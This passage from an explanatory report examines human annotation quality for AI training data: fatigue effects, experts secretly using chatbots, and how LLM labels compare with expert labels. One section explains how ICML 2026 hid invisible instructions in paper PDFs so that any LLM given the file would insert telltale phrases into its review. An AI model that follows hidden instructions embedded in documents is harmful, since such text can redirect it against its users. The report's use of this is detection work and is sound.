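Between the 10th and the 150th reading, the radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell by 2.7 percentage points. Their ability to tell cancers from healthy cases barely changed, but their threshold for flagging a case rose steadily, so the drop only resembles a vigilance decrement. Per 1,000 readings, they raised about 11 fewer false alarms and found about 0.3 fewer cancers. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to worry a healthy woman.

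### How both screening results can hold

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the English data do not rule out a decline as large as Norway's. The English study estimated that each five additional cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a margin of error from 0.994 to 1.0008. Between the 10th and the 200th case, that compounds to a fall in the odds of about 7%, with a margin from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%. In Norway, the number of cancers found per 1,000 readings fell 10% over the same stretch, from 4.0 to 3.6.

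If there was a real difference, a threshold shift could explain it. A reader who starts by recalling women with very faint signs of cancer can become stricter and lose almost only false alarms. A reader whose doubtful cases include more real cancers will lose some of those too. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that readers in both countries became stricter but started from different points. The populations also differed. The counts give 8.2 cancers found per 1,000 women in England and 4.2 correct alarms per 1,000 readings in Norway. (The English paper's text prints both rates about ten times too high.)

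Differences in the data may also matter. Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if one radiologist overlooked it and the other caught it, so a cancer that both overlooked did not lower their sensitivity figure. Similarly, an error that annotators share does not lower their agreement.

Norwegian radiologists could also change the order of their cases. They found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 among the first three readings of a batch but 3.8 after the 66th, probably because colleagues had pointed out suspicious cases, which they then read first. Backmann and colleagues left the first three readings out of their model. But if radiologists also moved some obvious cancers to the fifth or tenth place, for example, the later cancers would have been harder to spot, and sensitivity would have fallen even if nobody got tired.

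Even the threshold shift may not come from fatigue. After dozens of normal mammograms, a reader may expect another normal one and stop searching sooner. Rest does seem to undo part of the shift. English readers started with a recall rate of about 5% after a break of at least eight hours, compared with 4.7% when the researchers also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes. That fits recovery from fatigue, but it also fits readers forgetting how normal the previous cases looked.

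In AI data work, the task most like reading mammograms is reviewing other people's labels and finding a serious mistake in only a few. If the same shift occurs there, the reviewer will approve a growing share of labels as the session goes on, including some with mistakes. Comparing two long answers is less like reading mammograms. A mammogram takes about half a minute to read, and experts can often sense at first glance that something is wrong, which nobody can do with two pages of legal reasoning. The English specialists also had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, while annotators often start projects with unfamiliar instructions.

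### Long scoring sessions and long working days

Scoring spoken answers resembles rating a chatbot, because both involve applying a rubric to language. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters of the speaking section of the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. They scored about 14,000 recordings under four schedules, which differed in the length of the working day and in how long raters worked without a break. Of the recordings, 5,446 already had a "true" score and served as gold questions.

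In one experiment, raters who worked shorter days or shorter sessions scored more accurately and consistently on average, and got more done. The best schedule was a six-hour day split into three two-hour sessions. Accuracy was high overall, so the results do not suggest that long sessions make ratings worthless.

This is the most direct evidence that long sessions reduce accuracy in work similar to annotation, but if the groups were equal, each had only 18 raters, so a few unusually good ones could affect a group's result. Each recording also lasts about a minute and gets a single score. Comparing two long answers may be more tiring, because an annotator has to remember the first while reading the second.

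Studies disagree about whether radiologists become less accurate over a working day. *Errors in Radiology*, a review, describes research by Krupinski and colleagues in which radiologists were worse at detecting fractures and lung nodules after a long day. The review also cites a study of trainees on 12-hour overnight shifts, who made 29% of their errors in the last two hours, compared with the 17% expected if errors were spread evenly over the shift.

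*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that senior doctors corrected slightly fewer emergency reports written at night than during the day, though the difference could be due to chance. The night staff wrote about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 during the day, and the hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* found no significant link between accuracy and shift among radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, even though average workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next.

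These studies don't separate the effect of shift length from the effects of time of day, lost sleep and the number of cases per hour. Palermo found that essay raters on the evening shift were slightly less accurate than those on the day shift, but some of the evening raters may have come from another job. A freelance lawyer who starts annotating at 8 p.m. after a day in court may be tired from the first label, even though the supplier's software will record a short session.

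In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) found that university instructors gave lower grades and more negative, less polite comments to work they graded later in a sequence. The records came from Canvas, software that many universities use to collect and grade coursework. Georgetown University's *unintended consequences of order of grading* puts the difference in grades at 3 to 4 points out of 100. Students also complained more about grades given late in a sequence, according to a summary by Wang.

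Lower grades alone show that graders became stricter, not that they became worse at telling good essays from weak ones. An instructor who takes four points off every essay graded late in a session still ranks those essays correctly. The complaints could mean that the later grades were less accurate, but students also complain more when their grades are lower. Graders seem to find more fault as they go on, while radiologists report fewer problems, so a supplier cannot assume that every tired annotator becomes more lenient and add a fixed correction.

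### Three students and 3,565 tweets

Annotation projects often last for weeks, and agreement can fall during that time. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the time of every label in one such project for *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three undergraduates labeled tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. They were native speakers studying African languages, but they were not specialists.

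After training on 65 tweets, the students labeled seven batches of 500. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth, from 0.82 to 0.64. The researchers used a version of kappa that assumes chance would spread labels evenly over the categories. The students disagreed mainly about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. They did not disagree noticeably more on longer tweets, which suggests that the later batches were not simply harder.

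The researchers looked for "autopilot" labeling, in which an annotator repeats the same label without much thought. Runs of identical labels averaged 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training and between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weak for the third. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly from the fifth batch onward.

Careful labeling also produces runs of the same label. About 43% of the tweets in the finished dataset are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. If tweets in those proportions arrived in random order and a student labeled every one correctly, the average run would be about 1.6 tweets long. A student who gradually began labeling more doubtful tweets neutral would produce longer runs while still reading every tweet. The growth in run length is therefore a reason to check the later labels, but it doesn't prove that anyone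 stopped paying attention.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled the same tweet.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that annotators agree more when they label a tweet at the same time, because they probably have similar energy and have not yet had other sessions that change their standards. Later batches took longer and overlapped with university tests and deadlines, so more time passed between different students' labels for the same tweet.

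Copying would also produce higher agreement on tweets that the students labeled within a minute of each other. This is an inference, because the study contains no direct evidence of copying and the software did not show the students one another's labels. But they could have sat in one room or sent messages. All three labeled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they must have gone through long stretches of the list at nearly the same time. The sudden drop in kappa as the gap grew also fits copying or conversation better than similar energy levels. Students who labeled a tweet half an hour apart should have been about equally tired, yet their kappa was only 0.80, the same as for gaps of several hours.

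If the students did confer, their work may not have got worse when kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60. Conferring would have inflated the kappa for the first batch, which they finished at about the same time, and the kappa for the last batch would be closer to the agreement among three people working alone. The tweets had no independently known correct labels, so the data cannot show which batch was more accurate.

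### Telling fatigue from drift and boredom

Fatigue builds up during a session and eases with rest. Drift is a change in a rater's standards over days or weeks, and a night's sleep may not reverse it. Boredom can begin within minutes if the work is monotonous, and a change of task may help more than a break. All three can lower the agreement between early and late labels, but the timing differs. Fatigue should make labels shift during each session and return to their earlier pattern at the start of the next.

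*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how timing can identify drift in an annotator's judgments. Two annotators judged whether figures of speech in research papers were annoying. One called 5.6% of recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so tiredness during a session probably didn't cause the increase. The items were in random order, so the second batch probably wasn't more annoying than the first.

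An annotator's standards can also change within minutes. One annotator who worked on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several very subjective texts in a row, they gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they would have after neutral ones. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, also found that annotators' judgments depend on the order of the items. Even a well-rested physician may give a mediocre answer about warfarin a high score after seeing ten terrible ones.

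Raters can also improve as they go. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) had 240 workers score the same five items, between them covering every possible order. The workers gave similar scores at first, perhaps because they were saving extreme scores for later, but separated good items from bad more clearly toward the end. A fatigue study that compares the first few labels with the last few can miss a real decline if this improvement offsets it.

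Over longer periods, most studies find little change. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed long-term crowd workers and found that their accuracy fell by an average of 1.5% over their whole time on the platform, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that these workers may stop or take a break when they feel tired. In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), 20 experienced English teachers scored 100 TOEFL recordings in each of three sessions after training, and the additional experience had little effect. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared early and repeated labels of social influence techniques in text. Experts' agreement, measured on a scale like kappa's, rose slightly from 0.383 to 0.405, while non-experts' agreement stayed at about 0.29.

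These results may be too reassuring about paid experts. Crowd workers who can leave at any time often do so before they make many mistakes. An annotator who has waited weeks for a project and expects it to end without notice has a strong reason to keep working even when tired.

Suppliers already record how long each label takes, but speed is a poor sign of fatigue. English radiologists got faster without a clear loss of accuracy. The Setswana students cut the typical time between labels from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Their speed did not predict their agreement, and it increased most between the first and second batches, when kappa was stable. Faster work may mean that the annotator has learned the rubric or has stopped reading the second answer.

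Physical signs are also hard to interpret. Backmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which 13 radiologists blinked more after 20 examinations, but this does not show that they missed more. *Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment* (Paravattil and Wilby, 2019) reviews studies of people who grade medical and other health students. In some of these studies, assessors wore a device on the arm that vibrated at random moments, and researchers measured how quickly they switched it off. Assessors who judged two aspects of a performance agreed with one another more than those who judged seven, but the device detected no difference in their mental workload.

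That result also suggests that both the difficulty of each judgment and the number of hours worked affect accuracy. An annotator who must rate an answer for accuracy, safety, tone and completeness at once may do worse than one who rates only accuracy, even at the start of the day. Shortening a checklist may not help, though, since another study in the review found that assessors were equally accurate with 20 items and with 40.

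### What is known about comparing model answers

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used the rating task most similar to comparing long answers. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories, each 400 to 600 words long, by different AI models. They made six choices per pair, such as which story was more engaging. A typical pair took 5.2 minutes, so the whole job took around five hours, which they could spread over seven days.

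The researchers plotted the time each student spent per pair, in the order they worked, and found a stable pace. Four of the seven students reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their answers and two said "maybe." But the study could not measure whether accuracy fell, because these preferences have no known correct answer and the students agreed on only 53.8% of choices, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Five hours over a week is also much less than the days that some expert annotators describe.

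Even rested people often change their minds about model answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This inconsistency makes a moderate effect of fatigue hard to detect. A researcher would need about 1,400 repeated comparisons each from short and long sessions to show reliably that long sessions lower that figure from 68% to 63%.

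*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports a "quality degradation rate" of 0.08 per hour for people who choose between two answers, 0.06 for people who use a five-point scale and 0.03 for people who use the paper's own method. Each group had only five annotators, and the best result was for the method that the paper promotes. If 0.08 meant eight percentage points of accuracy, a rater who started at 90% would fall to 42% after six hours, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so the figure is unlikely to describe a steady loss of accuracy over a working day.

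Other papers assume that fatigue matters and plan around it without measuring it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) had each participant rate 620 model answers over two to four weeks, with no more than 60 per session to limit fatigue. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, let annotators take breaks during 200 comparisons for the same reason. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tested a system that accounts for fatigue when assigning work, but it used simulated annotators whose fatigue rose after a set number of labels. These precautions are sensible, but they aren't evidence that fatigue lowers accuracy, because the papers assumed that it does.

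*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains why even a small effect could matter. The paper is mainly about stress and distressing content, but its arithmetic also applies to fatigue. Suppose rested annotators choose a reassuring answer 50% of the time and tired ones choose it 65% of the time. If tired annotators supply a fifth of the labels, the overall rate is 53%. Buying more labels under the same conditions doesn't change that rate, and a reward model that fits those labels will score reassuring answers slightly too high.

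Nobody has shown that long rating sessions reduce accuracy in commercial preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it as a hypothesis and note that the available datasets often include the time of each label, but usually not the annotator's breaks, workload or hours on the task. An outside researcher who sees that a physician entered a label at 11 p.m. can't tell whether it was their first of the day or their two-hundredth.

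## How often annotators have a language model do the work

An annotator who is tired, short of time or underqualified for a task can ask a chatbot for the answer. No supplier or researcher appears to have published the share of paid experts who do this. Contractors who train commercial models describe colleagues who lost work over it, but they can't count the cases. Researchers have measured rates among paid crowd workers, most of whom are not specialists, and among the volunteer specialists who review papers for a scientific conference.

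### Contractors fired for using AI

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One said this happened "all the time" and that there were "tons" of offenders in a group of thousands. One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

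Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson replied, without giving figures, that the company's contracts strictly prohibit using LLMs to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

These accounts show that the problem exists at a large supplier, but they are too vague to give a rate. "Tons" among "thousands" could mean 50 people out of 5,000, which is 1%, or 500, which is 10%. Either figure would leave out everyone who escaped notice and might include some honest people, because the contractors who review their colleagues' work have to judge partly by impression. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. According to one internal document, they must not use AI detection tools, because these are unreliable, or tell a contractor what made them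 suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. A contractor who did write the text therefore has little specific evidence to dispute.

The ban on detectors makes sense if annotators write most explanations themselves. Suppose chatbots wrote 5% of 10,000 explanations, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 5% of the explanations people wrote. It would flag 450 chatbot explanations and 475 human ones, so more than half of the accusations would be false.

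Cox does not report the contractors' qualifications. Mercor calls its contractors experts, but some of the work on OpenAI projects is checking whether ChatGPT flatters its users, which doesn't require a professional degree.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Sabotage does more harm than random choices, because each wrong pick cancels a colleague's honest one. Checks for AI-written text would not catch either practice, because neither involves AI.

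For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), annotators gave preference labels on pairs of AI-written research plans. During a pilot, the researchers caught one annotator using an LLM. They then added warnings and hidden instructions to the task and told the annotation service to enforce a strict ban on LLM use. This case and the ChatGPT-written reasoning in Scale AI's Bulba Experts program show that LLM-written labels reach buyers, but neither one annotator in a pilot nor the description "tons" is enough to estimate how often this happens.

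### Measured rates among crowd workers

The best-known early estimate dates from 2023, when Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize abstracts. They used a text classifier and keystroke records to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used an LLM. That figure is now mainly of historical interest. It could be too low for today's workers, because ChatGPT was only months old at the time, or too high for other kinds of task, because chatbots are especially good at summarizing.

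In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a newer test with 250 Americans in July and August 2025. The survey, about drones and privacy, mixed multiple-choice questions with questions participants had to answer in their own words. All participants had an approval rate above 98% on their platform and earned $1.25 for five minutes or $2.50 for ten. The survey software recorded keystrokes, changes of browser tab, and any text copied or pasted.

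Xu and Malkin counted someone as a suspected LLM user in any of these cases:

- The person copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere.
- The person pasted text at least once for every open-ended question.
- The pasted text contained words from a chatbot's own interface, such as "Ask ChatGPT".
- The person admitted at the end to using an LLM.

| Platform | Version of the survey | Participants | Suspected LLM users |
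|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes, with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The gap between Mechanical Turk and Prolific is far too large to be chance, but the 49 Mechanical Turk participants may not be 49 separate people. About 41% of them connected from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so a few organized groups may have supplied many of the answers.

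The differences within Prolific are much less certain. The 8% is four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. In the group asked not to use AI, the count was zero out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The longer survey did not lead to more LLM use, but a ten-minute survey is hardly comparable to a day of writing rubrics.

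Disabling copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk seems to have reduced LLM use without producing better data. In that group, 29.4% of participants gave answers that were unrelated to the question or just "yes" or "no" where the question called for more. The 27.5% estimate of LLM use is also rougher than the others, because Xu and Malkin could no longer rely on pasted text and had to judge each response individually. Slightly more participants, 31.4%, said they had used an LLM, though some of them may have been clicking at random.

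Xu and Malkin did not know for certain who had used an LLM. Someone who wrote every answer in a word processor and pasted it in would look like a chatbot user. Their method also can't distinguish a participant who had a chatbot invent an opinion from one who had it correct the grammar. This distinction matters for expert labels because a physician who chooses Answer A and has a chatbot tidy up the explanation has still made the judgment.

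Suspected LLM users in the experiment took longer than other participants, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though this difference could be due to chance. Reviewers on OpenAI projects who treat very fast work as a sign of AI may therefore be mistaken. Asking people whether they used an LLM is also unreliable. All 150 participants on Prolific denied it, including the five whom the software had flagged.

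Xu and Malkin found no sign that participants had used AI agents that operate a web browser. In February 2026, they tested three commercial agents on the same surveys. Google's Gemini refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity's agent completed it 63 times between them, and in 61 of those cases the agent reported that an AI had filled in the form.

### Peer reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs

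Peer reviewers of scientific papers are a closer match to expert annotators because they read specialized work, score it on a scale and explain the score in writing. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field, received 24,661 papers in 2026 and had 17,886 reviewers. Its organizers assigned each reviewer one of two rules. The first banned any use of LLMs, and the second allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to evaluate the paper or draft the review.

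ICML 2026 chose two rules for the use of LLMs in reviews because past reviewers disagreed (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). About 40% of those surveyed strongly preferred a ban, and about 30% strongly preferred being allowed to use LLMs. The organizers applied the ban only to people who had asked for it or said they could accept either rule.

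To check compliance, the organizers hid text in each paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, instructing any LLM given the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. If both appeared in a review, somebody had almost certainly given the paper to an LLM.

This check caught 506 reviewers who were under the ban, in 795 reviews, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, reported in March 2026. Of the 506, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who had to review other people's papers in return for submitting their own. The organizers rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 people. The other 108 had no such paper at stake. (The first version of the announcement wrongly described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, and the organizers later corrected it.)

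The announcement put the 795 reviews at about 1% of the total, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use LLMs. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), reviewers under the ban wrote roughly 53,000 reviews, so the check caught 1.5% of those. The ban applied to 63% of reviewers, or about 11,000 people, so the check caught about 4.6% of them at least once.

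### Why the hidden phrases accuse almost nobody falsely

Some people naturally write in the style that ordinary AI detectors look for. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method that ICML adapted, point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that a style detector would wrongly flag such a person repeatedly. Hidden phrases avoid this problem because the organizers choose them at random, so a reviewer's style has almost no effect on whether both phrases appear.

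The number of possible phrases has to be very large because the conference checks so many reviews. One version that Rao and colleagues tested told the LLM to open its review with a particular five-word phrase, such as "This paper explores the key", out of 1,200 possibilities. An honest reviewer would use the chosen phrase by chance at most once in 1,200 reviews, which could still mean as many as 44 false accusations among 53,000 honest reviews. With two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000, the chance of picking any given pair is below one in ten billion. The ICML organizers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the check would wrongly flag even one review under the ban. They also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was reporting it.

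### Why 1.5% is a lower bound

The check misses some reviews because LLMs don't always follow the hidden instruction. In the organizers' tests shortly before the deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. If the figure was 80%, correcting for the missed reviews would raise the rate only from 1.5% to about 1.9%.

A much larger gap arises because the check was designed to detect only reviews whose text came more or less directly from an LLM that had read the file. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar method would leave no phrase in the review for the check to find, although the ban covered that too. Among the reviewers who were allowed to use LLMs, 91.5% said in an anonymous survey that they had used one, but the same check flagged only 2.9% of their roughly 34,000 reviews.

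The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so the people it caught were probably among the least careful.

Kim and colleagues report two other measures of LLM use under the ban, and both are far higher.

| Measure | LLM use under the ban | Counted among | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | 1.5% | about 53,000 reviews | Misses most kinds of use |
| Hidden phrases | about 4.6% | about 11,000 reviewers | Misses most kinds of use |
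| Anonymous survey | 22.5% | 732 reviewers | Relies on who replied and how honestly |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 51.8% | 500 reviews | May count light editing |

The survey took place in July 2026, after the organizers announced the accepted papers. Of the 732 respondents who said they were under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted to using an LLM. Only about 7% of all reviewers responded. Of those who answered a question about awards, 41% had won the conference's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of reviewers overall. Adjusting for this raised the rate only slightly, to 23.3%. The organizers did not invite reviewers they had already caught breaking the ban. If the respondents were typical of everyone else, including the reviewers who were caught would bring the rate to about 26%. The true rate could be higher still, since people who broke a promise may not admit it even anonymously.

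The 500 reviews came from reviewers who had accepted either rule and whom the researchers then randomly assigned to the ban. Pangram classified 48.2% of the reviews as human-written and the other 51.8% as AI-generated or mixed. This is weak evidence that half of the reviewers broke the ban, because the ban allowed ordinary grammar checkers, some of which may now rely on LLMs, and detectors often mistake editing for writing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they frequently labeled human reviews as LLM-written when an LLM had only polished them.

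Among reviewers whom the researchers randomly allowed to use LLMs, the detector Pangram classified only 35.4% of 500 reviews as human-written, about 13 percentage points less than among similar reviewers who were banned from using them. The detector may make mistakes, but it should make them about equally in both groups, so the ban probably changed some reviewers' behavior.

### From peer reviewers to paid annotators

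The survey suggests that for every expert who lets an LLM make the judgment, several others use one for something milder. Among all reviewers who reported using an LLM, the most common purposes were polishing their own text (73.8%) and understanding the paper (66.5%). The figures for reviewers who were allowed limited help are a closer measure of LLM-written labels. Of 425 such reviewers, 14.8% had an LLM identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses and 16.2% had it draft an outline or part of the review, both of which the rule prohibited. In total, 36.5% reported at least one prohibited use.

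The flagged reviewers also seem to have used LLMs selectively. Reviewers under the ban wrote almost five reviews each on average, but the check flagged only 1.6 reviews per person caught. If the typical offender had copied every review from an LLM, and the check had caught 80% of copied reviews, it would have flagged about four. Only 51 of the 506 flagged reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged. A supplier that inspects only one or two of an annotator's labels could easily miss the ones an LLM wrote.

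When Kim and colleagues asked about inappropriate LLM use, reviewers often blamed too many papers, too little time, and uncertainty about how much help was acceptable. Paid annotators describe similar pressure. The retail specialist, for example, turned to chatbots when the time allowed for a task shrank. But the ICML reviewers were unpaid, and it is unclear whether payment would make inappropriate use more or less common. An annotator paid per task gains more from finishing quickly, but also risks losing income if caught. Suppliers may monitor people while they work, which ICML did not do. But suppliers ban LLMs for everyone, while ICML applied its ban only to reviewers who had agreed to it and exempted those who strongly preferred to use LLMs.

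The ICML figures are therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate among paid physicians or lawyers. But they show that some experts use LLMs even after explicitly promising not to and despite a serious penalty. If a fifth of unpaid specialists break such a promise, a supplier would need good evidence to claim that its own rate is close to zero.

### Why a single letter leaves so little evidence

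All of these methods need text long enough to contain evidence such as two random phrases, a distinctive style or an invented reference. A review of several hundred words is long enough, but a preference label may be only the letter A. If an attentive physician and a chatbot both choose A, no detector can tell their labels apart.

A hidden instruction has the same limitation. It could tell a chatbot to pick a particular answer, but an annotator choosing between two equally good answers would pick that one half the time anyway. ICML got the odds of a coincidence below one in ten billion with two phrases in one review. A supplier would need 34 matching choices in a row to do the same.

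The supplier could instead compare many of an annotator's choices with a chatbot's. If a physician and a chatbot each choose correctly on 90% of pairs and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on 82% of pairs, so an annotator who agrees with the chatbot on 99% looks suspicious. This comparison becomes less useful as chatbots improve. If both are right on 98% of pairs, they will agree on 96%, and an excellent physician will look much like someone who copies the chatbot.

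Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a better comparison, which asks whether an annotator adds anything to what an LLM already provides. The buyer first has an LLM answer the questions and groups them by its answer. Within each group, the buyer then measures how often two annotators agree on the same question, and subtracts how often their answers match when the questions are different:

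annotator's score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

In a hypothetical set of 50 pairs of medical answers, the chatbot picks B every time. Two physicians each choose A on 10 pairs, and 8 of those are the same pairs, so the physicians agree on 46 of the 50, or 92%. If the buyer compares one physician's choice on one pair with the other's choice on a different pair, they match about 68% of the time, because both usually pick B. The score is the difference, 24 percentage points. An annotator who copies the chatbot agrees with either physician 80% of the time whether the buyer compares the same pair or different ones, so that annotator scores zero.

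The method only works if several people answer the same questions and know something the LLM does not. A physician who never has reason to overrule the chatbot would also score zero. The method can also count shared errors as insight, because two physicians with the same false belief about spacing doses would overrule the chatbot on the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels with simulated cheating. It was more robust than the alternatives at finding annotators who copied an LLM or answered at random on some of their questions. They concluded, however, that catching every form of cheating may require checking many answers against the truth. The cheating was simulated, so the tests don't measure how common it is.

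The other option is to monitor how people work. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), participants labeled online posts about well-being, and the software flagged anyone who copied a post. The researchers discarded the flagged labels but acknowledged that no procedure could completely rule out AI use. Behavior is also easy to misread, since a careful physician might copy a drug's name to look it up in a medical database. Xu and Malkin found that suspected LLM users changed browser tabs more often than others, but a rule based only on tab changes missed many of them and wrongly flagged many other people. The number of mouse clicks was almost the same in both groups.

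Many suppliers ask for a written explanation along with the choice, which gives a reviewer text to examine. But a chatbot may have written the explanation without having made the choice. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question about a short passage. Three leading chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected LLM users did, compared with 91% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people had a chatbot write their long answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them. An annotator who works this way could pick Answer B at random and then have a chatbot write a convincing defense of it.

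## What changes when the label comes from a language model

The best argument for tolerating LLM-written labels is that they may be more accurate than the labels they replace. A current chatbot would probably answer questions about drug interactions more accurately than an impostor, or than a dermatologist who has forgotten how warfarin works. A buyer who cared only about average accuracy might therefore benefit from the deception.

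### Tasks on which a model matches the experts

Early results were unimpressive. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave models the written guidelines for 1,000 items that specialists in finance, law and biomedicine had already labeled. Four models that answered directly averaged 64% to 69% accuracy. They did much better on one legal dataset (84% to 87%) than on the other (43% to 47%). Asking them to reason step by step lowered all four averages. The answer key was the experts' consensus, so a model was marked wrong if it was right where the experts were wrong. Developers have since released much stronger models.

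Experts also disagree with one another, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts judged 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the median of the three experts' ratings. This slightly favors the model, because the median is steadier than any one expert's ratings. But the model was clearly more reliable than crowd workers, and it tended to agree with the experts on the questions where they agreed with each other.

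Newer models do well on some medical grading. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave three leading models the rubrics that physicians had used to score answers to clinical cases. The table shows how often the models' scores matched the physicians' scores.

| Type of case | Physicians with each other | Best model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
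| Teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Published case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

An annotator with one chatbot subscription would not always have the best model for the task. On the landmark cases, Gemini matched the physicians 68% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 did so 28% to 30% of the time.

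Applying a detailed checklist seems easier. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a small OpenAI model and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items.

The result most favorable to models comes from a South African hospital. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had pairs of senior specialists diagnose 300 patients and then score a model's diagnosis of each. A second human panel and a jury of three models rescored 30 of those diagnoses, and the jury's scores were closer to the original scores than the second panel's were. The sample is small, and the researchers had calibrated the jury to the human panels' scores, which may have improved its agreement with them.

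How accurate a model's labels seem depends heavily on which expert sets the standard. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), one clinician approved 52% of 50 medical answers and another approved 70%. Four models approved between 66% and 84%, so all were more lenient than the first clinician, but not all were more lenient than the second. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a model that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) add in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that agreement with people proves little if those people judged inconsistently or had vague instructions.

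A strong language model is probably more accurate on average than an annotator with false credentials, and on some rubrics it is about as accurate as a physician.

### What the buyer was paying for

A developer can cheaply have its own model compare two answers. The developer pays a physician because the physician may have knowledge the model lacks, so the most valuable labels are those that correct the model.

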